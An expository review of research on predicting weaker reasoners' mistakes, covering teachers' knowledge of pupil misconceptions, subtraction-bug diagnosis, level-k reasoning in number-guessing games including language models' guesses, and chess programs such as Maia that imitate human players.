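Pupils learned more when their teachers could predict their mistakes. The researchers tested pupils at the beginning and end of the school year and measured their gains in standard deviations of the first test's scores. On the 12 questions with a popular wrong answer, pupils gained 0.56 if their teacher knew both the right answer and the common mistake, 0.40 if the teacher knew only the right answer, and 0.37 if the teacher didn't know the right answer. Knowing only the right answer made little difference on these questions.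 It mattered much more on the other eight, which had no dominant wrong answer. On those, pupils gained 0.77 if their teacher knew the right answer and 0.31 otherwise.

This doesn't prove that knowing the misconceptions caused the better results. The teachers had volunteered for the study, and those who could predict mistakes may have taught better in other ways. Years of teaching experience explained no significant further difference once the analysis included both kinds of knowledge. Pupils who did badly on a few reading and mathematics questions made no significant progress on the 12 questions, whatever their teacher knew. Chen, Sonnert and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of high school life science teachers' subject matter knowledge*, found a similar pattern in biology classes. Pupils did better if their teacher knew the answer, and better still if the teacher could predict the most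 common mistake, especially when that mistake was much more common than the others.

Sadler and Sonnert also found that neither kind of knowledge carried over much from one topic to another. A teacher who understood electrical circuits, and knew what pupils got wrong about them, was not noticeably better at teaching chemical reactions. A general talent for understanding beginners would probably have helped with both, so teachers seem to learn about pupils' mistakes one topic at a time.

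### Diagnosing a pupil's arithmetic

Adults find it much easier to do arithmetic than to work out why a child can't. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher thought for much of the school year that he answered arithmetic questions at random. When a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one, and he did the same in multiplication. For 2975 + 1828, he wrote 3191 instead of 4803. In the units column, 5 + 8 makes 13, so he wrote 1. Because this sum came from a word problem and he had done the working on scrap paper, his teacher concluded that he couldn't do word problems either. Brown and colleagues admit that they also thought he was erratic until they found the rule.

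A teacher can also infer a rule that fits a pupil's wrong answer but isn't the one the pupil used. A pupil called Max works out 437 − 284 by taking the smaller digit from the larger in every column, and gets 253. His teacher tells him that he forgot to take 1 from the 4 when he borrowed, which would also give 253. Max never borrows, so the correction makes no sense to him. The teacher could have distinguished the two explanations by giving him 52 − 38, where forgetting to take 1 from the 5 gives 24 and Max's method gives 26.

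Brown and colleagues wrote a computer game called BUGGY to help teachers practise diagnosing pupils' errors. The program breaks a skill such as subtraction into smaller procedures and stores a correct version of each and, on average, two or three faulty ones. It simulates a pupil by replacing a correct version with a faulty one. The player sets it sums until she thinks she has found the fault, then has to answer five new sums as the pupil would. The program can also diagnose a real pupil by trying faults, singly and in combination, until it reproduces all of the pupil's answers. Because different skills share procedures, one fault can explain errors in both addition and multiplication, as it did for the boy.

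The researchers tested the game on 24 trainee teachers, who played it in pairs for about an hour and a half. Before and after, each trainee tried to explain seven sets of a pupil's wrong answers that followed a rule, and three that didn't. The trainees could presumably do all of the arithmetic, but at first they correctly explained only 55 of the 168 rule-based sets, or 33%. Afterwards they explained 75, or 45%, although the game had not shown them any of the faults in the second test. The number of explanations that contradicted the pupil's answers fell from 27 to 13. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice. But the trainees can hardly have become better at adding and subtracting in an hour and a half, so better arithmetic is unlikely to explain the rest.

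Some of the trainees' difficulty came from how they tested their ideas. One saw that the pupil answered 199 to 19 + 9, and then set 23 + 6 and 81 + 8, which the pupil answered with 236 and 818. He concluded that the pupil writes the bottom number after the top one. For 8 + 12 he predicted 812, but the right prediction was 128, because the pupil always puts the single digit last. He had set only sums with the single-digit number at the bottom, so none of them could have disproved his theory. A cleverer person might have thought of the other possibility sooner, so general reasoning ability may well help an observer choose informative questions, though the observer still has to ask them.

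### Deriving mistakes from the correct method

Brown and Burton used this approach to build the catalogue of faulty subtraction procedures from pupils' tests. A catalogue records which mistakes pupils make but doesn't explain why they make those and not others. Brown and VanLehn tried to derive the mistakes from the correct procedure. If they had fully succeeded, someone who understood subtraction perfectly might be able to predict children's mistakes.

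Brown and VanLehn's theory begins with correct subtraction, written as 12 rules. They remove a rule, as if the pupil had never learned it or had forgotten it, and then follow the remaining rules until they reach a step that the pupil can't carry out. They call this an impasse. They assume that the pupil will improvise a "repair" and carry on, rather than stop as a computer program might.

Suppose the pupil is missing the rule for borrowing when the top digit is too small. She then gets 52 − 38 wrong.

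1. In the units column, no rule mentions borrowing, so she applies the ordinary rule and tries to take 8 from 2.
2. She knows that she can't take a larger number from a smaller one, so she is stuck.
3. She swaps the two digits so that she can carry on, and ends up with her usual answer, 26.

She could have made other repairs at the third step. If she thinks of someone who has two apples and loses as many as possible, she will write 0. She could also leave the column blank or give up. The same repairs are possible if she is missing a different rule. For example, if she remembers to take one from the tens but forgets to add ten to the units, she will still face the impossible 2 − 8, with only 4 left in the tens column.

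| Repair | Doesn't know to borrow | Forgets to add ten to the units |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the digits | 26 | 16 |
| Write zero | 20 | 10 |
| Leave the column blank | 2 in the tens, nothing in the units | 1 in the tens, nothing in the units |
| Give up | No full answer | No full answer |

Some missing rules don't cause an impasse. A pupil who borrows in subtraction but forgets to take one from the tens never gets stuck, and will confidently write an answer that is ten too large.

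The theory also includes "critics", which rule out repairs that would look wrong to the pupil. One critic rejects any repair that would leave a blank in the middle of an answer. Brown and VanLehn added it because, without it, the theory produced a procedure that experienced diagnosticians considered too absurd for any child to use. But it also rules out a procedure that some children do use, in which they leave a blank wherever they ought to borrow.

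The theory generated 33 procedures. Pupils were known to use 21 of them, one was correct, and one was absurd. Nobody had yet seen a pupil use the other ten, but some seemed likely to turn up, since only 16 of the 33 had been known faults three months earlier. These successful predictions are impressive because the researchers derived the faults before finding them in any child's work. But the catalogue contained 89 faults by then, so the theory accounted for less than a quarter of them.

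Even this partial success depended on studying pupils. Brown and VanLehn compared many ways of writing out the rules and kept the one that best matched the catalogue. They also chose the repairs and critics partly for how well they fit it. A mathematician who knew only how to subtract would have no grounds for expecting children to swap two digits or to dislike gaps in their answers. Once she knew these habits, her understanding of the correct procedure would help her work out which errors they would produce, including in problems that no child had yet attempted.

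By 1981, Friend and Burton had listed 110 basic subtraction errors, which pupils can combine in many ways. But Orey and Burton reported in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (1992) that programs designed to diagnose subtraction errors still failed on about half of the children they analysed.

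## Number-guessing games: predicting how far others reason

Estimating how far other people will carry a line of reasoning is simpler than finding the faulty rule behind a pupil's subtraction errors, and economists have studied it with a number-guessing game. Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100 at the same time, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Economists call this a beauty contest, after newspaper competitions described by John Maynard Keynes, in which readers tried to pick the face closest to the average preference of all the competitors. Investors face a similar problem during a bubble, because they want to sell their shares just before everyone else does.

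### Why the rational answer loses

The average can't be above 100, so the winning number, which is two thirds of the average, can't be above 66.7, and nobody has good reason to choose a higher number. If all the players realise this, the average can't be above 66.7, and the winning number can't be above 44.4. Repeating this reasoning lowers the limit to 29.6, then 19.8, and so on towards 0. Everyone choosing 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which no player could gain by changing only their own number.

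Each step relies on a further assumption about the other players. A player only has to be rational himself to rule out numbers above 66.7. To rule out those above 44.4, he must also believe that the others are rational, and to rule out those above 29.6, he must also believe that they believe this about each other.

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had 67 people play this game in groups of 15 to 18. Nobody chose 0, and the average was 36.7, which made the best choice about 25. If one player in a group of 17 had chosen 0 while the others averaged 36.7, the winning number would have been 23, and everyone who chose a number below 46 would have beaten that player.

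All of Nagel's players made an error if the standard is the equilibrium of 0. But they were trying to win, and for that 0 is a worse choice than 33, because it misses the best number by 25 instead of 8. Even a perfect reasoner can't win reliably without knowing how imperfectly the others reason, and nobody can work that out from the rules.

### Level-k reasoning

Nagel explained the results by how many steps of "what will they think I think" each player carries out. A level-0 player picks at random or settles on 50, the middle of the range. A level-1 player expects the others to average 50 and chooses two thirds of that. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1, and so on. A level-$k$ player therefore chooses

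$$50 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k,$$

which gives 50, 33, 22, 15, 10 and 7 for levels 0 to 5, and approaches 0 as $k$ grows.

Almost half of the choices in Nagel's experiment were close to 33 or 22, and very few players reasoned further. But about 40% of the choices weren't close to the number the model predicts for any level, so the model describes many players poorly.

In this model, players who reason further don't always predict other people better. The actual average was 36.7. A level-1 player expects 50, which is about 13 too high. A level-2 player expects 33, about 3 too low. A level-3 player expects 22, about 15 too low, and a level-10 player expects about 1. Level-2 players forecast best, and each further step of reasoning makes the forecast worse unless the player realises that the others stopped reasoning earlier.

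Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw everyone's numbers after each one. The groups' median choices fell from between 28 and 35 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the fourth, but the players didn't seem to be reasoning any further. The most common choice was still about two steps of reasoning below the previous round's average. Most players adjusted towards the number that would have won the previous round.

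In a variant called the cognitive hierarchy model, players expect the others to be a mixture of lower levels. For example, a player who thinks that two fifths of the others are at level 0 and three fifths at level 1 will expect an average of 40 and choose 27. This player does well, but only because the model assumes that each player knows the relative numbers of people at lower levels.

Both models also assume the asymmetry between stronger and weaker minds. Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012) point out in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* that players in these models never consider that someone might reason further than they do. So even though such models fit people's choices fairly well, this is weak evidence that stronger reasoners understand weaker ones. Measuring players' ability separately and telling them about their opponents would provide better evidence.

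### When players know their opponents' ability

Gill and Prowse (2016) did this in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*. They gave 780 students at the University of Arizona a Raven test, which asks for the missing piece in each of 60 visual patterns. They split the students in each session into a top and a bottom half by score and put them in groups of three. Some groups came entirely from one half and others were mixed. All the students knew which half each member of their group came from. Each group played ten rounds, with a target of 70% of the average and a prize of $6 a round. After each round, the students saw all three numbers chosen in their group.

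In the first round, the two halves chose almost the same numbers, averaging 42.9 for the top half and 43.6 for the bottom half. But by the tenth round, the average had fallen to 4.3 in groups of top-half students and 8.2 in groups of bottom-half students. In mixed groups, the two halves continued to choose similar numbers on average, yet the top-half students earned $3.56 more over the ten rounds, in which the average student earned $20. They can't have won more just by choosing lower numbers, so they were probably better at anticipating what their opponents would do next.

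Gill and Prowse then estimated the average level of each kind of player. Here a level-0 player repeats the previous round's average, a level-1 player chooses 70% of it, and a level-2 player chooses 49% of it.

| | Level with abler opponents | Level with less able opponents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-half students | 1.97 (all top-half group) | 1.76 (mixed group) | 0.21 |
| Bottom-half students | 1.52 (mixed group) | 1.63 (all bottom-half group) | −0.11 |

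The top-half students reasoned further when they faced more able opponents. The bottom-half students did not, and their small change in the opposite direction could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant, but the top-half students' adjustment was small. If the previous round averaged 40, a player who moved from level 1.76 to level 1.97 would lower his choice from about 21 to about 20.

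Both halves also stopped reasoning too early. Players at level 3 or 4 would have earned the most, whoever they faced. In mixed groups, top-half students earned $4.61 less than the best-paid type of player over the last nine rounds, and bottom-half students earned $7.75 less. Gill and Prowse also suggest that losing to abler opponents discouraged the bottom-half students in mixed groups, which is a different reason why they may not have learned to reason further.

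Gill and Prowse also gave 270 of the students personality questionnaires and found that more agreeable and emotionally stable students earned more. A one-standard-deviation increase in this combined trait was worth 13 cents a round, compared with 11 cents for the Raven test score. Earlier research had linked agreeableness to better theory of mind.

Other studies conflict on whether ability predicts who adjusts. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Fehr and Huck in which people below a certain level of ability didn't adapt to their opponents. Georganas, Healy and Weber let people play against whoever had scored highest or lowest on a quiz about strategic reasoning. According to Agranov and colleagues, some players adjusted to the stronger opponent, but neither their own quiz scores nor their levels predicted which players would.

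A later study by Gill, Prowse and two colleagues, which Alekseenko and colleagues also describe, separated cognitive ability from judgment. People with higher cognitive ability moved towards 0. People with better judgment also chose lower numbers, but were less inclined to choose 0 itself. Their judgment looks like the skill needed to win the game, which is knowing how far other people will reason.

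### Limits and beliefs

A player who chooses 33 may be unable to reason further, or may expect everyone else to choose at random. Agranov and colleagues separated these explanations by varying the players' opponents. They told some undergraduates that they faced seven other students, some that they faced seven economics graduate students trained in such games, and some that they faced seven computers choosing at random.

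Against the computers, the best choice is the number $x$ that equals two thirds of the group's average with $x$ included. The computers' numbers should add up to about 350, so

$$x = \frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{350 + x}{8},$$

which gives 31.8. A player capable of ten steps should choose the same number as a player capable of one. About half of the students (49%) chose a number from 30 to 37, which suggests that the other half couldn't manage even one step. Students averaged 35.1 against other students and 28.6 against the graduates.

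Another 54 students chose a number for every mixture of computers and graduates. As graduates replaced computers, 43% steadily lowered their choices, from an average of 34 against seven computers to 16 against seven graduates. Another 44% changed their numbers in no consistent direction, and their averages stayed around 45 whoever they faced. Anyone who had seen only the first group's choices against computers would have underestimated how far they could reason.

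These results also count against the assumption that people can't allow for minds stronger than their own. Agranov and colleagues suggest one way they might do it. A level-2 student, who would normally choose 22, supposes that the graduates are one step ahead and will choose about 15, so he chooses about 10. He can do this without knowing how the graduates actually think. But a player can adjust in the right direction and still misjudge the opponent, and Agranov and colleagues report that the students were wrong about what the graduates had chosen.

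Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, built a model that includes both limits and beliefs. A player keeps reasoning until the next step would take more effort than it is worth to him, and this sets his limit, $\hat{k}$. If he expects his opponent to play at level $k_{\text{opp}}$, he plays at level

$$k = \min(\hat{k},\ k_{\text{opp}} + 1).$$

A player reasons as far as he can against someone he considers more sophisticated. But if he considers his opponent less sophisticated, he reasons only one step further than he expects them to, so his choice no longer shows how far he can reason.

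Alaoui and Penta tested this with 120 students in Barcelona, using a two-player game. Each player names a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the opponent gets 20 extra tokens, and if both name the same number, each gets 10 extra. An unreflective player names 20, the best reply to that is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11. The players were told whether their opponents studied sciences or humanities, or had scored high or low on a test. They chose lower numbers, and so reasoned further, when they thought their opponents were more sophisticated and when the bonus for being one below was larger.

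In the model, a stronger player may also need to know how well the weaker one thinks he can reason. Suppose a player can reason five steps and knows that his opponent can manage three. He expects her to name 17, so he names 16. But if she thinks he can manage only one step, she will expect 19 and name 18, and he should name 17. To test whether people think about this, Alaoui and Penta had some students play against a number chosen against a different opponent, such as one that a humanities student had chosen against another humanities student. The results were consistent with the model. However, the experiment tested whether players respond to their beliefs about each other, which they can do even if those beliefs are wrong.

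### Language models as players

Alekseenko and colleagues asked five language models to play 16 scenarios from earlier experiments with people. They told the models who the opponents were, such as first-year economics students or the audience of a game theory conference, and collected 50 answers from each model in each scenario. The table gives the models' average guesses in four of these scenarios and the number that would have been best against the people in the original experiment.

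| | Half of the average, students | Two thirds, students | Two thirds, first-year economics students | Two thirds, game theory audiences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.1 | 36.7 | 29.3 | 19.0 |
| Best number | 13.5 | 24.5 | 19.5 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.2 | 14.9 | 23.3 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 22.0 | 26.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6 | 22.2 | 23.7 | 21.6 |
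| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0 | 2.8 | 15.9 | 0.7 |

The models guessed lower than people in 18 of these 20 cases, and Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models tend to see opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. But a player who predicts people perfectly will also guess below their average. Compared with the best number, 11 of the guesses were too low and 9 too high. Only Llama 4 Maverick overestimated people's reasoning in all four scenarios. GPT-4o came within 3 of the best number against Nagel's students.

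The guesses are harder to interpret because Alekseenko and colleagues told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A model that took this as a request to answer like a typical student should have guessed near 37 in Nagel's game, but all five guessed far lower. Several of these guesses were still quite good as attempts to beat human players. The guesses also depended on the wording of the instructions. When the researchers rephrased them with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average guess in Nagel's game rose from 22.2 to 33.5 and Gemini's fell from 14.9 to 7.5.

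All five models adjusted their guesses to the opponents described. In a game with a target of two thirds, GPT-4o guessed 8.6 on average against people who do well on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, and 30.4 against people who do badly. People with better scores do choose lower numbers, so the adjustment was in the right direction.

Some of the models' other adjustments matched stereotypes better than they matched how people actually played. All five models guessed higher against first-year economics students than against Nagel's students, presumably because first-years sound like beginners, but the real first-years had chosen lower numbers. An experiment with people found that anger made them play worse but found no evidence that sadness did. The models correctly guessed higher against angry opponents, but four of the five also guessed higher against sad opponents than against people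 in a neutral mood. Gemini's average rose from 0.04 to 13.7.

Alekseenko and colleagues also compared older Llama models of different sizes. Against Nagel's students, the smallest model guessed 53 on average, the second largest 34 and the largest 18. The best guess was 24.5, so the largest model guessed too low on average. Alekseenko and colleagues nevertheless interpret the lower guesses of larger models as growing sophistication, because they are closer to the equilibrium.

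Other language models have reasoned less far than people. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, Lu (2025) found that the models tested played between levels 0 and 1. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people played against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which both chose 50, so anyone who expected them to play rationally overestimated them. All of these models are now old. More recently, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) found in *Not Yet* that people outperformed language models at a different game, Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides troops among several battlefields without knowing how the opponent has divided theirs.

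With only two players, the guessing game requires no prediction. The average lies halfway between the two numbers, and two thirds of it is below that point, so the lower number always wins. For example, if one player chooses 20 and the other 50, the target is 23.3. Choosing 0 wins or ties whatever the opponent does, which makes it a dominant strategy. In an experiment by Grosskopf and Nagel, only 10% of students and 37% of conference attendees chose 0.

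Alekseenko and colleagues collected 500 answers from the five models in this version and had GPT-4o classify the explanations. None of the explanations included the point that 0 is best whatever the other player does. GPT-4o mini, for instance, chose 22 after reasoning that students without training might choose about 50 and working down from there to 33 and then 22. Llama 4 Maverick's choices averaged 0.9 against conference attendees but 18.7 against students. Choosing higher numbers against weaker opponents could only reduce its chances of winning.

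## Chess programs predicting the moves of weaker players

Chess has a steadier standard for mistakes than a guessing game, where whether a number is a mistake depends on what everyone else picks. The best chess programs play so much better than people that they can estimate how much almost any move harms a player's chance of winning. Ratings also measure players' ability precisely. They rise when players win and fall when they lose, and someone rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three quarters of the time. Players from beginners to the world champion have played more than a billion games on the free website Lichess, which publishes the moves. Researchers can therefore check whether a program that beats everybody can also predict what weaker players will do.

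### Strong engines as predictors

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, ran this test with two chess programs. Stockfish, the computer world champion at the time, searched possible continuations and scored the resulting positions with rules human experts had developed. Leela, an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero, searched with the help of a neural network that had learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers sorted Lichess games into nine groups by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900, and took about 500,000 positions from each. They left out the first few moves of each game, which many players memorise, and moves by players who were nearly out of time. They counted a match whenever a program chose the move the person had played.

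Stockfish matched 33% to 41% of the moves, and the best version of Leela matched up to 46%. A typical position has at least 20 legal moves, so both did far better than chance. But Stockfish did best with strong players. Its deepest-searching version matched players rated 1900 about 5 percentage points more often than players rated 1100. Stockfish is right when a person finds the move it would choose itself, and its skill doesn't help predict what the person will play otherwise.

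The test shows that a program can play far better than any human without being good at predicting human moves. Neither engine contains a model of people, though, so a strong player who studied weaker ones might still predict their moves well.

The usual way to make a chess engine beatable is to limit how many moves ahead it searches. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested Stockfish at 15 search depths and found that a shallow version doesn't predict weak players best, as would be expected if those players went wrong mainly because they don't look far ahead. Stockfish matched at most 39.1% of moves at depth 1, 35.4% at depth 5, and 41.1% at depth 15, where it plays far better. Every version matched strong players more often than weak ones. The researchers conclude that anyone using Stockfish to predict a weak player should use the strongest version available.

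Researchers can also weaken the engine Leela by stopping its training early. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested several such versions, whose best results ranged from 26% to 46% of players' moves matched. None predicted players of one rating much better than players of another. One version matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

A weakened engine probably makes different mistakes from a weaker human player. A shallow search misses everything beyond its depth limit, even familiar patterns, but overlooks nothing within it. A person might remember a standard five-move attack but fail to notice a bishop on the far side of the board.

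### Learning from human games

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then built Maia, a program that uses the same kind of neural network as Leela but learns from games between people to predict the move the player made, rather than to find winning moves. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in a single 100-point rating band.

Maia predicted players' moves with an accuracy of 46% to almost 53%. The lowest figure came from using the version trained on 1900-rated players to predict the moves of 1100-rated players. Each version was most accurate for players rated close to those it was trained on and got steadily worse further away, a pattern that Stockfish and Leela did not show. Every version of Maia also predicted moves more accurately than every version of Stockfish and Leela at all ratings from 1100 to 1900.

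Showing Maia the last six moves by each player raised its accuracy by about 3 percentage points, perhaps because those moves reveal what a player is planning. Letting it search ahead, even briefly, lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 points. Searching ahead makes a chess program stronger, but it led Maia away from the moves that people find natural.

The nine versions also often chose the same moves as each other. The versions for players rated 1100 and 1900 agreed in 65% of positions, and none of the nine agreed that often with any version of Stockfish or Leela. Mediocre human players seem to have more in common with good ones than with a weakened engine.

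### Predicting mistakes

Most human moves are reasonable, so a program could match many of them without predicting any mistakes. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg therefore grouped the moves by quality. All the models tended to be less accurate on worse moves, as we would expect if there are more ways to go wrong than right. Predictions were most accurate when a position had only one good move, which is often an obvious one, such as recapturing a piece. Maia still predicted moves more accurately than Leela at almost every level of quality, including the worst moves.

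They trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers a player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, and used Stockfish's evaluations to measure this. The network learned from 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. The test contained equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right half the time.

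| Method | Accuracy from the position alone | Accuracy with ratings, clocks and Stockfish's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (a standard statistical method) | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| Simple neural network | 62.9% | 66.0% |
| Network modelled on AlphaZero | 67.7% | 71.7% |

These figures would be less useful in a real game, where blunders are much rarer. Suppose one move in ten is a blunder, and the best network correctly classifies 72% of blunders and 72% of other moves. In 1,000 moves, it would flag 72 of the 100 blunders, along with 252 moves that were not blunders.

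The researchers tried using Maia to predict blunders, but the specialised networks did far better. A model that is good at predicting which move someone will play is therefore not necessarily good at predicting whether they will make a mistake, even when both predictions draw on the same games.

Blunders were easier to predict for a group of players than for an individual. For positions that had occurred in more than ten games, the best network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than a tenth of players would blunder. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg suggest that grouping many decisions averages out the noise. The comparison isn't exact, though, because recurring positions come almost entirely from the beginning or end of a game.

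### Maia-2 and Maia-3

The nine versions of Maia learned separately, so one might predict the right move, the next a terrible mistake, and the next the right move again. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs, and trained it on 169 million games. They compared it with the earlier programs on the same test positions.

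| Share of moves matched | Players rated up to 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Over 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 3 | 36.2% | 38.3% | 40.7% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 40.0% | 44.3% | 47.8% |
| Maia for 1100-rated players | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| Maia for 1900-rated players | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

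Searching more deeply improved Stockfish's predictions by about 4 percentage points for the strongest group and by less than 1 point for the weakest. Maia-2's improvement over the best version of Maia was also smallest for the weakest group, at only 0.2 points.

On average, Maia-2 beat its nearest rival by 1.9 points. To find out why, Tang and colleagues trained another copy of Maia-2 on the data that had been available to Maia. They attributed 73% of the gain to the network's design and 27% to the additional games. But the new design could also learn from games between players of unequal strength, which Maia's training had left out, so some of the gain they credited to the design came from using more of the data.

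Maia-2's predictions change more smoothly with rating than those of the original Maia versions. The probability it gives to the correct move rises steadily with rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original versions. Like them, it is less accurate when people play worse moves. But it usually gives a higher probability than Maia does to the move the person played, and this advantage is larger for errors and blunders than for the best moves.

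*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which correctly predicted 57.1% of players' moves on a test where Maia-2 predicted 52.0%. Its network treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit and learns how the squares are related, such as whether a rook could move between them. A smaller version of Maia-3, with fewer than a quarter of Maia-2's parameters, reached 55.4%. No program could get close to 100% on such a test, because a player doesn't always choose the same move in the same position.

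The comparison somewhat favoured Maia-3, because the test used fast games like those Maia-3 was trained on, while Maia-2 was trained on slower ones. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) compared the two on slower games and found Maia-3 still ahead. Its accuracy was 52.1% against Maia-2's 48.7% for players rated 900 to 1200, and 58.8% against 51.8% for players rated 2100 to 2300. The improvement was about twice as large for the stronger group.

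Monroe and colleagues also used their new design in Leela, which made the engine more than 100 rating points stronger and helped it beat Stockfish in several tournaments. The same improvement in learning produced both a better player and a better predictor of players. Here, a general ability to learn from games did help with prediction, but the two networks still had to be trained on different games.

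### Inside Maia-2

When Maia-2 predicts a beginner's blunder, it might fail to detect the threat that the beginner misses, or it might detect the threat and predict the blunder anyway. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined the network's internal workings to find out which happens. They collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at its lowest rating setting but the best move at a higher one, with nothing else changed.

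They then listed 172 features that a computer can check exactly, such as whether a piece has more attackers than defenders or whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once. For each feature, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's internal numbers whether the feature is present. The probes were right 96% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and their accuracy hardly changed across the 11 rating settings. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate at the lowest. Maia-2 therefore represents these features whether it is predicting an expert's moves or a beginner's.

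Jiao and colleagues next tested whether the network's internal state at low settings contained enough information to find the best move. They retrained only the final layer, which turns that state into a choice of move. For ratings below 1200, the share of positions in which Maia-2 chose the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Final layers trained only on the highest setting did almost as well, at 80.0%. Without any retraining, strengthening the internal signals associated with the relevant feature raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when the researchers strengthened random signals.

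Jiao and colleagues conclude that the rating setting mainly changes how these features influence the choice of move. The network computes the features at every rating level but uses them less when it imitates a weak player.

Some of this stability follows from Maia-2's design. The network analyses the board before the ratings enter the calculation, and its later stages add to that analysis instead of replacing it. The 82.8% figure also depends partly on how the researchers trained the new layers. They trained each layer for one feature, such as a threatened piece on a particular square, using only positions where the best move responded to that feature. The choice of positions was therefore a strong hint about the feature. On positions involving other features, the new layers did worse than the original layer at most rating settings.

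The 172 features describe only the current board, so the study provides little evidence about plans that take several moves. In their earlier work on Maia-2, Tang and colleagues found that their probes recovered Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position better at higher rating settings. They found no such change for simple facts, such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. The network could be representing threats at every setting but representing their importance less accurately at low ones.

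A beginner who blunders may not have seen the threat. Maia-2 can predict the blunder and reproduce it on demand through a different process, so its internal workings are poor evidence of why the beginner went wrong.

### Playing with a weaker partner

Strong players sometimes have to allow for a partner's mistakes. In a variant called "hand and brain", one player (the brain) names a type of piece and a partner (the hand) chooses a move with it. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain and has a weaker partner, he often avoids the best move and picks one that will suit the partner better.

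Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, built chess programs that do something similar. They used hand and brain and also a tag-team game, in which a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it. Each team paired a strong program with a copy of Maia that imitates players rated 1100. The strong program was Leela on one team and one of three programs designed to work with Maia on the other.

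The most successful of these in the tag-team game considers its own possible moves and the four ways in which the next two coin tosses could fall. It uses Maia to predict what the weak players would do and Leela to estimate the resulting chances of winning. It then picks the move $m$ with the best average,

$$m^* = \arg\max_m \frac{1}{4}\sum_{s} w(m,s),$$

where $s$ is a pair of coin tosses and $w(m,s)$ is the chance of winning. Suppose that a sharp attack gives an 80% average chance when a strong partner has to follow it up, but only 40% when a weak one does. A quieter move gives 70% and 60%. Leela would choose the attack, which is better with perfect follow-up. The new program would choose the quieter move, which averages 65% instead of 60%.

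| | Score against Leela in the tag-team game | Score against Leela in ordinary chess |
|---|---|---|
| Program that looks two moves ahead using Maia and Leela | 66.5% | 14.0% |
| Leela retrained on tag-team games | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia with added search | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| Maia alone | 7.5% | 0.0% |

All three designed programs beat Leela in team play despite losing heavily to it in ordinary chess. Resembling the weak partner wasn't enough by itself, since a team of two copies of Maia scored only 7.5%.

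The best program made slightly worse moves than Leela, but its partner played better than Leela's partner. On average, each of its partner's moves lowered the team's winning chances by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for Leela's partner. Hamade and colleagues found that the program gained more by setting traps for the opposing Maia than by helping its own partner. A version that only set traps scored 62.5%, and one that only helped its partner scored 57.0%.

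These programs needed a model of their partner's particular errors, and matching its overall strength was not enough. When Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with a weakened Stockfish of similar strength, the best program's score fell from 66.5% to 44.0%. A version redesigned around the weakened Stockfish scored 55.0%. An approximate model was still useful when the partners were similar. When the partners were models of 23 individual people, the best program predicted their moves using a general version of Maia at the nearest rating, and it clearly beat Leela in 18 cases. However, all of the weak partners were programs, so these results don't show how well the method would work with people.

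An earlier study that did involve people, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), used a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and make soup together. Programs that had practised only with copies of themselves worked very well with those copies. When paired with a simple model of human play, they did significantly worse than programs designed to work with that model. The pattern was the same with real people, though weaker.

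A program that practices with a copy of itself learns habits that only the copy shares. If both cooks have learned to pass each other on the left, for example, neither learns what to do when someone steps to the right. Carroll and colleagues found that the programs designed for human partners did better because they adapted to what the person was doing. They also found that a model of a human helped a program that planned its actions by calculation only if the model matched the partner exactly.

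Even the programs that had learned from human play struggled when people did something unusual. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes how people could confuse them by leaving plates on several counters. The programs could still carry out every step needed to make more soup, but they stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

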